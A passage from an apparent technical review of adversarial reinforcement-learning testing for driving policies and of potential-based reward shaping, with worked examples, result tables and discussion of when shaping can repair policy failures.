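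A follower without this fault could probably have avoided these crashes. At the lowest friction tested, 0.4, a car can brake at about 3.9 m/s², less than the front car's 6 m/s². Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres apart, and the front car slows to 17 m/s. If the follower brakes fully at once, the gap shrinks by about 7.5 metres. Each second of delay shrinks it by at most another 13 metres. So a car that kept its target headway and reacted within a second or two would have had plenty of room.

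In earlier manual tests, each network had driven for ten hours behind a car performing preset manoeuvres, including emergency ones, and neither had crashed. The imitation-learned network had looked safer, since its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, against 1.11 for the reinforcement-learned one. The adversary reversed that ranking. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces safer drivers in general, because the tests compared only one network of each kind, and the two differed in design as well as training.

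The comparison with manual testing also favors the adversary, which had over 8,000 simulated hours. It first collided with the imitation-learned network after an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes, depending on the speed range. That is roughly 20 to 86 hours of driving, so ten hours of adversarial training would often have found nothing either. A random driver with the same 8,000 hours would have been a fairer comparison.

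### Dense and sparse rewards

The headway reward is dense, meaning that the adversary gets feedback at every step on whether it is getting closer to causing a failure. A sparse reward is given only when a failure occurs. With a sparse reward, the adversary cannot earn more by tailgating than by causing a crash, but it has nothing to learn from until it causes a failure by accident. If an untrained adversary causes one crash in 10,000 episodes, its reward is 0 in the other 9,999.

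Fan and colleagues used a sparse reward, 1 for a collision that followed an attack and 0 otherwise, and made the problem harder by allowing at most four attacked steps per episode. To help the adversary get started, they collected successful attacks by earlier adversaries and trained an "expert" to imitate them. They then penalised the new adversary for acting differently from the expert. The weight of this penalty was proportional to a power of the gap between the best possible return and the adversary's recent average, so the expert's influence faded as the adversary improved. If that power is 2, for example, the weight is proportional to 0.8² = 0.64 when the adversary succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and to 0.2² = 0.04 when it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

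The attacks targeted policies trained with three standard algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) in two situations, a left turn without traffic lights and a merge from a slip road. Without attacks, the policies crashed in at most 2 per cent of episodes.

| Tested policy | Left turn, no expert | Left turn, with expert | Merge, no expert | Merge, with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.7% | 63.7% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
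| SAC | 72.3% | 81.2% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3 | 39.2% | 80.5% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

These are collision rates averaged over five trained adversaries. About four fifths of the total improvement comes from one case, the left turn with TD3. Without the expert, results in that case varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 22.9 percentage points, against 0.6 with the expert), so the expert seems to have mainly prevented unlucky runs. In the merge, the expert barely improved the results and in one case made them worse. It was weak there, causing collisions in only 16 per cent of episodes when it attacked the PPO policy by itself. Imitating old attacks may also steer the adversary towards failures testers already know about.

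A reward can also combine a sparse part with a dense part that is unrelated to failure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026), the adversary receives one value at the end of an episode if it has caused a crash and another if it has not. At every other step, it receives a small reward for moving forward and for speed. Chang (2026) explains in *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that the dense part encourages the adversary to discover unusual trajectories.

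### Keeping the adversary plausible

An adversary with too much freedom can cause failures that no policy could prevent. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a lead car that is allowed to drive backwards on a highway. No cruise control could stay safe behind it, so crashes are easy to find but useless.

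The simplest remedy is a physical bound, such as the limits on the front car's speed and acceleration. The reinforcement-learned follower appeared faultless when the front car's top speed was 30 metres per second, but not when it was 35. A bound set too low hides real failures, so any report of a search needs to state its bounds.

Traffic rules are harder to express as bounds, because a rule may concern a sequence of events. Qin and colleagues write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing events over time, and rank them by importance. The adversary earns reward for the other car's failure only if it has kept every rule. Otherwise it receives a fixed penalty for the most important rule it broke and for every rule ranked below that one. Suppose the rules are, in order, not to reverse, not to speed and not to leave the lane. Reversing brings three penalties, even if the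 adversary keeps the other two rules, while only leaving the lane brings one. The adversary therefore cannot gain by breaking an important rule to keep a minor one.

Another approach is to reward the adversary for driving well itself. Srinivasan and colleagues give it 1 if only the tested car crashes, 0.5 if both crash, and −1 if only the adversary does. The 0.5 is high enough that ramming the tested car can be the better choice. Suppose ramming always works, but attempts to make only the tested car crash succeed 40 per cent of the time and otherwise earn nothing. Ramming then earns 0.5 on average, and the other attempts earn 0.4.

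*Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) gives each adversary a personal goal, such as reaching a destination quickly and safely. The adversary's reward is the sum of a personal part and a weighted adversarial part, so it loses some of the personal part if it crashes. Wachi tested the method on a system that followed fixed rules, in a simple two-dimensional world and in a driving simulator, but the same idea works for a learned policy. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes in which each side failed, with one adversary.

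| Adversary's reward | Simple world: tested agent | Simple world: adversary | Driving: tested car | Driving: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial only | 98.9 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Both | 8.6 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Both, with the full training method | 95.6 | 1.0 | 78.1 | 2.8 |

When trained with only the adversarial reward, the adversary drove into the tested agent. Adding the personal reward stopped this but also removed most of the tested agent's failures, until improvements to the training brought them back. In one example, the adversary made the tested car hit a rock without touching anything itself. The adversary's low failure rate shows that it drove safely, but not that it drove like a normal road user, since a car can behave very oddly without crashing.

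### Several adversaries

With more than one adversary, it may be unclear which of them caused a failure. Suppose the tested car crashes when one car brakes in front of it and a second blocks the next lane, while a third drives far behind. If all three earn the same reward, training reinforces the third car's behavior even though it did not contribute to the crash.

Wachi identifies the contributors by rerunning the episode with fewer adversaries. If the tested agent still fails with only one adversary present, that adversary is a class 1 contributor. The method then tries the remaining adversaries in pairs. If two of them cause the failure together, like the braking car and the blocking car, both are class 2 contributors. With ten adversaries, the method needs 10 runs to test them singly, up to 45 for pairs and up to 120 for groups of three. Wachi argues that testing small groups is enough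 in practice because most accidents involve few cars.

The method then divides the reward over time, turning one sparse reward into many small ones. Each contributor's share at a given step is proportional to e^(−βd), where d is its distance from the tested agent. With β = 2 and distances of 2, 1 and 0 on three successive steps, the shares are about 2, 12 and 87 per cent. This assumes that the decisive action happens close to the tested agent, which is false if, for example, a car forces another to swerve and is far away by the time of the crash.

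Finally, the method stores failed and successful episodes separately and draws training examples from both in fixed proportions, so that failures still appear regularly in training even when they are rare. In the simple world, three adversaries trained with the plain combined reward made the tested agent fail in 12.9 per cent of episodes. Dividing the reward over time raised this to 74.3 per cent, identifying contributors to 82.9 per cent, and separate storage to 99.2 per cent.

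It is doubtful whether the second improvement helps. Identifying which adversaries contributed should change nothing when there is only one, yet the figure rose from 60.8 to 79.6 per cent in that case. Differences of this size may reflect variation between training runs.

Qin and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all the adversaries as one agent that chooses every car's action. This leaves only one reward to assign, but the number of possible joint actions multiplies with each added car. Three cars with five actions each have 125 joint actions.

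### Finding more than one kind of failure

Each adversary that Kuutti and colleagues trained tended to settle on one way of causing collisions, which differed between runs. In one run, the front car repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower came close while accelerating. In another, it first slowed both cars to a low speed, then accelerated away and braked once the follower was catching up. The training objective included a small bonus for varied actions, but this only adds randomness around the current strategy.

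The simplest remedy is to train several adversaries from different random starting points and pool the failures they find. Another is to give the adversary a bonus for finding new failure paths, as Corso and colleagues did. A tester also needs a measure of variety, because many crashes may come from the same fault.

Chang and colleagues measured the number and variety of failures. The cars they tested used rule-based cruise control and lane changing. The adversary drove ahead of them, received 346 numbers from simulated laser scanners, and controlled its own acceleration and steering. It succeeded if the cars behind came too close to each other while it kept a safe distance. Searching for a violation of a formal requirement is called falsification.

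They compared this adversary with the cross-entropy method, a simpler search that samples the parameters of a preset manoeuvre, keeps the most successful samples and draws the next ones near them. In a single-lane line of cars, the cross-entropy method found about 528 failures per 1,000 samples and the trained adversary about 104. On a road with several lanes, the adversary found about 155 and the cross-entropy method about 118. This may be because a preset manoeuvre covers most of what can go wrong in one lane, but not the combinations of steering and braking that several lanes allow.

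However, the adversary was slower. On the multi-lane road, each of its simulations took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the cross-entropy method. At those speeds, the cross-entropy method finds about 2.5 times as many failures per hour, even where the adversary finds more per sample.

The results on variety were mixed too. Chang and colleagues used two measures of how evenly the failures cover the space of possible crashes. The adversary did slightly better on both in the single lane. On the multi-lane road, it did better on one and clearly worse on the other. Chang and colleagues also conclude that its failures were more realistic, because its driving differed less on average from that of a non-adversarial car, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

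### Testing agents that already earn nearly the maximum

Some searches look for situations in which the tested agent earns little reward. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that this method fails for well-trained agents. In Cart Pole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful episode earns 500, so a start state from which the agent barely survives gives the same reward as an easy one. An adversary rewarded with the negative of the agent's reward would earn −500 in every episode until the first failure, so its reward would not guide it toward one either.

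Their alternative chooses only the start state and trains no adversary. It begins with the start states a person would expect to be hardest, such as a cart that is near the edge of the range and already moving fast. After that, it picks start states as far as possible from those already tested. Suppose the start state is one number between 0 and 1, and the earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The point furthest from all of them is 1, at a distance of 0.3, so the next test is at or near 1, and the one after that is near 0.5. When the start state consists of several numbers, the method handles them one at a time, because finding the furthest point exactly would take too long.

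Lin and colleagues count a test as valid only if some sequence of actions would have passed it, so a failure on a valid test is close to an avoidable failure. They tested four agents, each of which failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure for their method and three others. MDPFuzz relies mainly on the agent's reward, and G-Model trains a generative model to propose tests.

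| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest first, then spread out | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

In Cart Pole, where the reward doesn't measure how close the agent came to failing, MDPFuzz needed nearly five times as many tests as random testing. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, low rewards surround the failures and MDPFuzz was by far the best, though it first needed 2,000 preparatory runs that the test count does not appear to include. The human guess was also slightly wrong in this task, because the failures lay to one side of the region that Lin and colleagues had expected to be hardest.

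In the three tasks simple enough to map, many failures formed clusters in the expected places, even for agents from different training algorithms. Others were isolated points elsewhere, which only evenly spread tests are likely to find. This kind of search takes little compute, so it is a sensible first step before training an adversary. However, it changes nothing after the first action, so it cannot find a failure that occurs only if another car brakes at a particular moment.

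### What a failed search shows

A failure case proves that the tested policy can fail. If the search finds none, the policy may still fail against an adversary with different observations, actions, limits or reward, or in a search with a larger budget.

In 19 of 20 attempts on the Mountain Car agent, G-Model ran 100,000 tests without finding a failure. Random testing found 56 failures in the same number of tests on the same agent. G-Model had concentrated on the wrong part of the range, and more tests there would not have helped.

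The number of training episodes also affects whether an adversary finds a failure. When the front car could drive at 17 to 35 metres per second, the adversaries of Kuutti and colleagues took an average of 2,451 episodes, out of 2,500, to cause their first collision with the car driven by the reinforcement-learned network. With a slightly smaller budget, they might have reported no collisions in that range. In the two ranges with a top speed of 30 metres per second, they found none in 25,000 episodes. The rule of three cannot be used to conclude that the network fails in less than 0.012 per cent of episodes, because an adversary chooses its own test situations, so its episodes are neither a sample of normal traffic nor a complete search of abnormal traffic.

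A failed search is stronger evidence that a policy is sound if the same method has found faults in other policies. In the 17–30 range, the adversaries caused hundreds of collisions per run with the imitation-learned network, so they could find at least one kind of fault. Their failure against the other network suggests that it lacks that fault, but is weaker evidence about other kinds. Testers can also plant a known fault in a copy of the policy and see whether the adversary finds it.

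If a problem is small enough, a tester can calculate the worst case instead of training an adversary to search for it. The six-by-six grid has only 1,296 pairs of positions, so the tester can compute the highest collision probability that any adversary could achieve against a frozen policy. If that probability is zero, no adversary that moves under the same rules can cause a collision from the given start.

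## Potential-based shaping and what it can repair

Once an adversary has found failures, the developer can change the reward and train the policy again. A common change is to add a reward for progress, such as a bonus for each step towards the goal. This may help the agent learn to avoid the failures, but the agent may also learn to collect bonuses and ignore the goal. Potential-based shaping prevents this by restricting the form of the extra reward, which also limits the failures it can repair.

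The developer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to its ordinary reward. Suppose the agent on the grid is five moves from the goal, with γ = 0.95. The developer could set Φ to minus the distance to the goal, counted in moves, or (by mistake, say) to plus the distance.

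| Move | F with Φ = −distance | F with Φ = +distance |
|---|---|---|
| One step nearer | 0.95 × (−4) + 5 = +1.2 | 0.95 × 4 − 5 = −1.2 |
| One step away | 0.95 × (−6) + 5 = −0.7 | 0.95 × 6 − 5 = +0.7 |
| Into the outer wall, staying in place | 0.95 × (−5) + 5 = +0.25 | 0.95 × 5 − 5 = −0.25 |

The first potential rewards steps towards the goal and the second rewards steps away from it, but neither changes which policies are optimal.

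### Why the optimal policies stay the same

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) when it leaves. The same happens in every later state, so everything cancels except the two ends:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

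This is a telescoping sum. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions don't affect it. The start cell of the grid is ten moves from the goal, so every completed episode gains exactly 10 with Φ = −distance and loses 10 with Φ = +distance.

Taking a detour to the goal doesn't change the discounted sum of the shaping rewards. For example, let Φ = −distance to the goal and the discount factor be 0.95. An agent that starts two moves from the goal and goes straight there earns shaping rewards of 1.05 and 1, which have a discounted sum of 1.05 + 0.95 × 1 = 2. If it first steps away and back, it earns −0.85, 1.1, 1.05 and 1, which also have a discounted sum of 2.

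Shaping changes every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same, including the bad ones. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds whatever the transition probabilities are. It also holds for tasks that never end, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows.

The theorem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It has two halves:

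- If F has the potential-based form, every optimal policy of the shaped MDP is optimal in the original one, and vice versa.
- No other form of F guarantees this without further knowledge of the MDP's transitions and rewards.

The theorem assumes a finite set of states. Klassen's (2016) presentation of the result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lists two more conditions for γ = 1. There must be a final state that the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1. Without its step limit, the grid would break the second condition, because an agent could walk into a wall forever.

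Klassen also gives a proof that uses Q-values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation turns it into the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, so the optimal Q-values there are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). In a cell five moves from the goal, with Φ = −5, all four Q-values rise by 5, so the best move doesn't change. The values of any fixed policy shift by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy is as close to optimal after shaping as it was before.

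Under the second half of the theorem, a reward that is not potential-based can still leave the optimal policies unchanged in a particular environment. For example, raising the reward for reaching the goal from 100 to 101 is not potential-based, but the shortest routes on the empty grid remain optimal. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that such rewards exist in every non-trivial environment. A developer who uses a reward outside the potential-based form has to check that it preserves the optimal policies in the environment where it will be used.

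### Bonuses that make circling profitable

In the best-known failure of an extra reward, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, quoted by Klassen) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward when riding towards the goal and lost nothing when riding away.

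The same thing can happen on the grid. Suppose each step nearer to the goal earns a bonus of 3 and a step away adds nothing. A step nearer then gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step away gives −1, so a round trip earns 1. Without discounting or a step limit, the agent can repeat this forever and collect more reward than any route to the goal gives.

With γ = 0.95 and the usual 100-step limit, a bonus of 3 is harmless, but a bonus of 15 makes it optimal to walk up to the goal and never enter it. An agent next to the goal receives 115 if it enters, but a discounted total of about 125 if it steps away and back for the roughly 90 steps it has left. This behavior becomes optimal only when the bonus exceeds about 14, a threshold that a developer would probably not guess without doing the calculation.

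Under potential-based shaping, a round trip can earn a positive shaping reward, but it doesn't raise the total. Suppose Φ = −distance and the discount factor is 0.95. An agent five moves from the goal that steps away and back earns −0.7 + 0.95 × 1.25, or about 0.49. The round trip also delays the remaining shaping reward by two steps, which reduces its value from 5 to 0.9025 × 5, or about 4.51. The total is therefore 5 with or without the round trip. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) likewise notes that single moves around a cycle may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

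### Shaping as a choice of starting values

In tabular Q-learning, potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding the potential Φ(s) to the initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that starts with a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards with one that starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards. Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

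In an example with a learning rate of 0.5 and Φ = −distance, an agent five moves from the goal steps nearer for the first time. The shaped learner starts with entries of 0, so its entry changes by 0.5 × (−1 + 1.2 + 0 − 0) = 0.1. The unshaped learner starts with −5 in this cell and −4 in the next, so its entry changes by 0.5 × (−1 + 0.95 × (−4) + 5) = 0.1. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all four moves in a cell. Both learners therefore choose actions in the same way under any rule that depends only on the differences between a state's Q-values, such as ε-greedy exploration.

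Switching on shaping after finding a failure therefore has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to every entry of the existing table and continuing to train with the old reward. If the table was wrong for some rarely visited states, the change may lead the agent to visit them and correct their values. If the table was already correct, the change introduces errors that further learning removes.

It also means that the effect of a potential depends on the values already in the table. Müller and Kudenko (2025) worked out how in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose every entry starts at the same value, Q_init. The first update of a move that does not end the episode raises its entry if the total reward, including shaping, exceeds (1 − γ) × Q_init, and lowers it if the total is smaller.

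On the grid, five moves from the goal, the total rewards are 0.2 for a step toward the goal, −1.7 for a step away and −0.75 for walking into the wall. If the table starts at 0, the threshold is 0, so only the step toward the goal gains value and the agent repeats it. If the table starts at 10, the threshold is 0.5 and even the step toward the goal loses value, so the agent then tries every other move. If the table starts at −40, the threshold is −2 and every move gains value, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first.

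Even a perfect potential can fail to help if the agent's value estimates start at the wrong level. Müller and Kudenko set Φ to the true optimal value of each cell on a 25-by-25 grid, so that optimal moves earned 0 and all others earned less. The agent soon found good routes when its estimates started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

Their remedy is to add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state that does not end the episode, which adds b to the reward for every step between such states. Setting b = (1 − γ) × Q_init − r cancels the effect of both the starting values Q_init and the ordinary reward r per step. They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. For each of three starting values, only the shift matched to that value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

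The results were less reliable when every step gave a reward of -1. With starting values of 0, the matching b is 1, which lowers all potentials by 1/0.05 = 20. Since the potential is zero where an episode ends, ending the episode anywhere then gives a shaping reward of about 20. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when an episode reached the 250-step limit. In some runs, the agent learned to return to the cell where an earlier episode had run out of time, and never found the goal.

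They also tried the shift with neural networks in place of tables. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of -1, only shifts of b = 0 and b = 1 produced policies that solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best ones, as the theory predicts. In Cart Pole, agents with a shift of zero or below learned faster than an agent without shaping, and agents with a positive shift almost completely failed. The theorem applies to all these potentials, so it does not help a developer choose among them.

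### Conditions that are easy to break

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, and this includes collisions as well as the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits the rule to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ. (The method it proposes breaks the rule on purpose to speed up learning, and restores the original optimum in another way.)

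A developer who wants to prevent collisions may be tempted to give them a very low potential. Suppose the agent is on (5,3), two moves from the goal, and another agent turns up on (5,4) at random in one attempt out of 20. There is also a safe way round through (4,3), (4,4) and (4,5), which takes four moves. With γ = 0.95, the direct route is worth 84.3 on average and the safe one 82.9:

- direct: 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × (−1 + 0.95 × 100) = 84.3
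- safe: −1 − 0.95 − 0.9025 + 0.857 × 100 = 82.9

The optimal policy therefore takes the direct route and collides 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the developer sets Φ to −100 for collisions and 0 everywhere else. The penalty for a collision is then 100 + 0.95 × 100 = 195, the value of the direct route falls to 79.6, and the safe route becomes optimal. The developer may have wanted this result, but it works because Φ is an ordinary penalty written as a potential, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything about its other effects.

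A numerical check can miss this mistake. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's progress scores as the potential, arguing that wrong scores can slow learning but cannot change the optimal policy. They tested four potentials on a three-state problem. The optimal policy was the same each time, even with a potential whose values were 10 to 20 times as large as the rewards.

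However, their numbers imply that the final state kept its potential. A constant potential of 1 lowered the optimal value from 0.9 to 0.71, but the value would have fallen to −0.1 if the final state's potential had been zero. A constant potential of −3, also kept at the final state, would have changed the optimal policy, because staying at the start forever would be worth 2 and finishing the task only 1.47.

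Sources disagree about which potential to use for the last state when an episode ends only because time runs out. Müller and Kudenko set it to zero here too. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the ordinary potential, because the last state is not a real ending. In long episodes, the choice hardly affects the return. After 100 steps on the grid, at the full distance of 10, the return differs by 0.95¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 0.06. The choice can still affect learning, as it did in the runs that returned to the cell where time had run out.

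The other condition concerns potentials that change during training. A developer might lower the potential around each newly discovered failure, for example. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the optimal policies still stay the same, provided that each potential is the one in force when the agent is in that state. As Bahrpeyma writes it, the shaping reward at step k is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

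The agent then gains the same value on arriving in a state as it loses on leaving, so the terms cancel as before.

Suppose the potential changes from −distance to −2 × distance while the agent is five moves from the goal. If the program used the old potential, −5, when the agent arrived and the new one, −10, when it left, the agent would keep a surplus of 5. At ten moves from the goal, the surplus would be 10. An agent that could predict the changes would earn more by being far from the goal when they happened.

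Mistakes of this kind can arise when a program reuses stored experiences. Bahrpeyma notes that updating only the arrival potential in an old experience breaks the cancellation. Updating both potentials preserves the form, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem each time the potential changes. A potential that depends on the distance to a moving opponent does not count as changing over time if the opponent's position is part of the state.

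### An experiment with walls and lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much shaping rewards with the same guarantee can differ in practice. They used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent starts at (1,1) on a nine-by-nine grid and has to reach (7,7) within 324 steps. A barrier with a single opening crosses the grid. The barrier is a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, with more for a quicker route. The map changes in every episode.

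The agent was a neural network trained with PPO. It had no memory and saw only a square of 7×7 or 5×5 cells. They compared several rewards:

- the task reward alone;
- shaping by the straight-line distance to the goal;
- shaping by the length of the shortest open path, which goes around walls and lava;
- straight-line shaping with a lower potential on cells next to lava;
- a bonus for each reduction in straight-line distance, with no deduction for moving away, which is not potential-based.

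Both distances were scaled so that the potential was −1 at the start. With one further variant, described below, there were 16 combinations of task, view and reward. Each had 10 training runs of three million steps. The table gives the results for the lava task. "Success over training" is the average success rate across the run, so it is higher for agents that learn sooner. "Early deaths" is the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

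| Reward | View | Success over training | Final success | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 7×7 | 56% | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line | 7×7 | 45% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Straight-line, lower next to lava | 7×7 | 47% | 64% | 56.3% |
| Shortest path | 7×7 | 84% | 93% | 28.9% |
| Bonus without deduction | 7×7 | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Task reward alone | 5×5 | 44% | 71% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line | 5×5 | 45% | 71% | 58.2% |
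| Shortest path | 5×5 | 79% | 89% | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning compared with the task reward alone. The improvement was only just statistically significant with the 7×7 view (p = 0.0499), but the evidence was stronger with the 5×5 view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed in the lava task. In the wall task with the 5×5 view, it slowed learning, and success over training fell from 94 to 82 per cent.

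This seems to be because agents trained on the task reward alone had trouble finding the opening. Once they had learned to avoid the lava, they mostly failed by running out of time, and in 88 per cent of those episodes they never crossed the line. The shortest-path potential leads agents through the opening, while the straight-line potential often leads them up to the lava beside it.

The straight-line potential also more than doubled early deaths compared with the task reward alone, and roughly tripled them with the smaller view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar attribute this to the potential being zero at the end of an episode. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava gives a shaping reward of +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives only about +0.12. The difference cancels out over a whole episode because an agent that dies misses all later shaping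 rewards, but an untrained agent has not yet learned the value of those rewards.

A developer might first try lowering the potential next to lava, but deaths increased with this change. This could happen because the potential is set to zero at the end of an episode, so lowering the potential of a cell beside the lava increases the shaping reward for stepping from it into the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had not fixed the comparison of deaths in advance, but they had predicted the increase from the mathematics.

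None of the 20 runs that used the bonus without a deduction learned either task. The agents moved back and forth until time ran out. A round trip between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and repeating it forever yields about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while finishing the task yields a task reward of at most 1. In an episode that ran out of time, the agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under potential-based shaping that used the same distance.

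It remains unclear why 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned anything in the wall task with the 5×5 view, when all 10 runs without shaping did learn. The failed agents went in loops. An obvious possible cause was the small positive shaping reward for staying in place, like the 0.25 for walking into a wall in the first example. This reward adds up over a long episode, and in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore ran another 10 runs with the potential raised by 1, which turns that reward into a penalty, but two of them still failed to learn. The network may have been unable to estimate the shaped values from such a small view, or the training software may have rescaled the rewards, but they tested neither explanation.

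The experiment covers two small tasks and one configuration of one algorithm. The program also computed the shortest path from the full map, which the agent could not see, so the improvement may come partly from this extra information rather than from shaping itself.

### Which failures shaping can repair

The theorem suggests a limit on what shaping can do for a policy that fails. The argument has three premises:

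1. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.
2. When a trained policy fails, either the failure is part of optimal behavior under the reward, or the agent has not finished learning.
3. Training again with the same optimal policies does not remove a failure that is part of optimal behavior.
4. Shaping can therefore repair only failures that come from incomplete learning.

No potential can make the safe route the better one for the agent that collides in one attempt out of 20. Its direct route is worth 84.3 and the safe route 82.9. With Φ = −distance, both values rise by 2, because the agent is two moves from the goal, so the direct route stays ahead. Müller and Kudenko similarly point out that if the original reward gives no incentive to end an episode at the goal rather than elsewhere, shaping cannot add one.

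In the lava task, by contrast, the agents that missed the opening were not behaving optimally, because wandering until time runs out earns 0 and reaching the goal earns more. The shortest-path potential raised final success from 76 to 93 per cent with the larger view.

In at least one sense, the first premise still holds when neural networks replace tables. The telescoping sum applies to every episode, whatever kind of policy produced it, so the best policy a given network can represent remains the best one after shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use the same reasoning for agents that see only part of the grid. But as Bahrpeyma stresses, the theorem describes the problem and not the learning algorithm. Training is also always finite. The three runs that ended in loops had the same best policy as the runs without shaping but never came near it. Shaping can therefore introduce failures as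 well as remove them, so a shaped policy needs testing like any other.

The second premise leaves out failures in situations that were absent from training. The car that Kuutti and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning crashed only when the car in front could drive faster than any it had met in training. Its policy may have been close to optimal for the traffic it was trained on. Shaping does not add new situations, so even if one calls this incomplete learning, the developer has to include the failure cases, or the adversary that produced them, in the new training run. Shaping may then help the agent learn from them faster.

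The third premise fails when there are several optimal policies and only some of them break the requirement. The empty grid has 252 shortest routes, and 120 of them pass through cell (2,2). Suppose the agent must stay off that cell, but the reward doesn't penalize entering it. An agent that settles on one of those 120 routes behaves optimally but breaks the requirement. A low potential on (2,2) can make the agent try other routes first and settle on one of the remaining 132, so shaping can repair this failure. But all 252 routes are still optimal, so further training may bring the agent back to (2,2). We can therefore conclude only that shaping cannot repair a failure that all optimal policies share.

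A developer can often tell which case applies by comparing returns. The developer looks for a policy that avoids the failure, for example by writing one by hand or by training with a much larger penalty, and measures the return of both policies under the original reward. If the policy that avoids the failure has a higher return, the agent had not finished learning, and shaping may help. If it has a lower return, as the safe route does, the failing policy is better than this alternative under the original reward. If no safer policy has as high a return as the failing one, the original reward has to change.

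Even when shaping could help in principle, keeping the guarantee may weaken its benefit too much. Forbes and colleagues tested three existing methods for adding exploration bonuses without changing the optimal policies. They used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that an agent hardly learns without such bonuses. None of the three methods did better than the plain bonus, which has no guarantee. Forbes and colleagues got better results with their own method, which corrects the bonus only when it would change which action is best.

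### Shaping against an opponent that learns

While the opponent is frozen, the agent faces an ordinary MDP and the theorem applies directly. If both agents learn, the best policy for each depends on the other, so the theorem has to be stated in terms of equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Bahrpeyma reports that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game, even when the potential changes over time, under the same rule about when to evaluate it.

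This can be a problem for a policy facing an adversary. Suppose the agent has to pass through one of two equally good gaps, the adversary can block one of them, and both choose at the same moment. In the only equilibrium, each picks either gap with probability 1/2, so the agent collides half the time, whatever potential is used for shaping. An agent trained by Q-learning may do worse, because it usually ends up with a deterministic policy. The adversary can then learn which gap the agent uses and block that gap every time, as happened to Littman's first soccer player.

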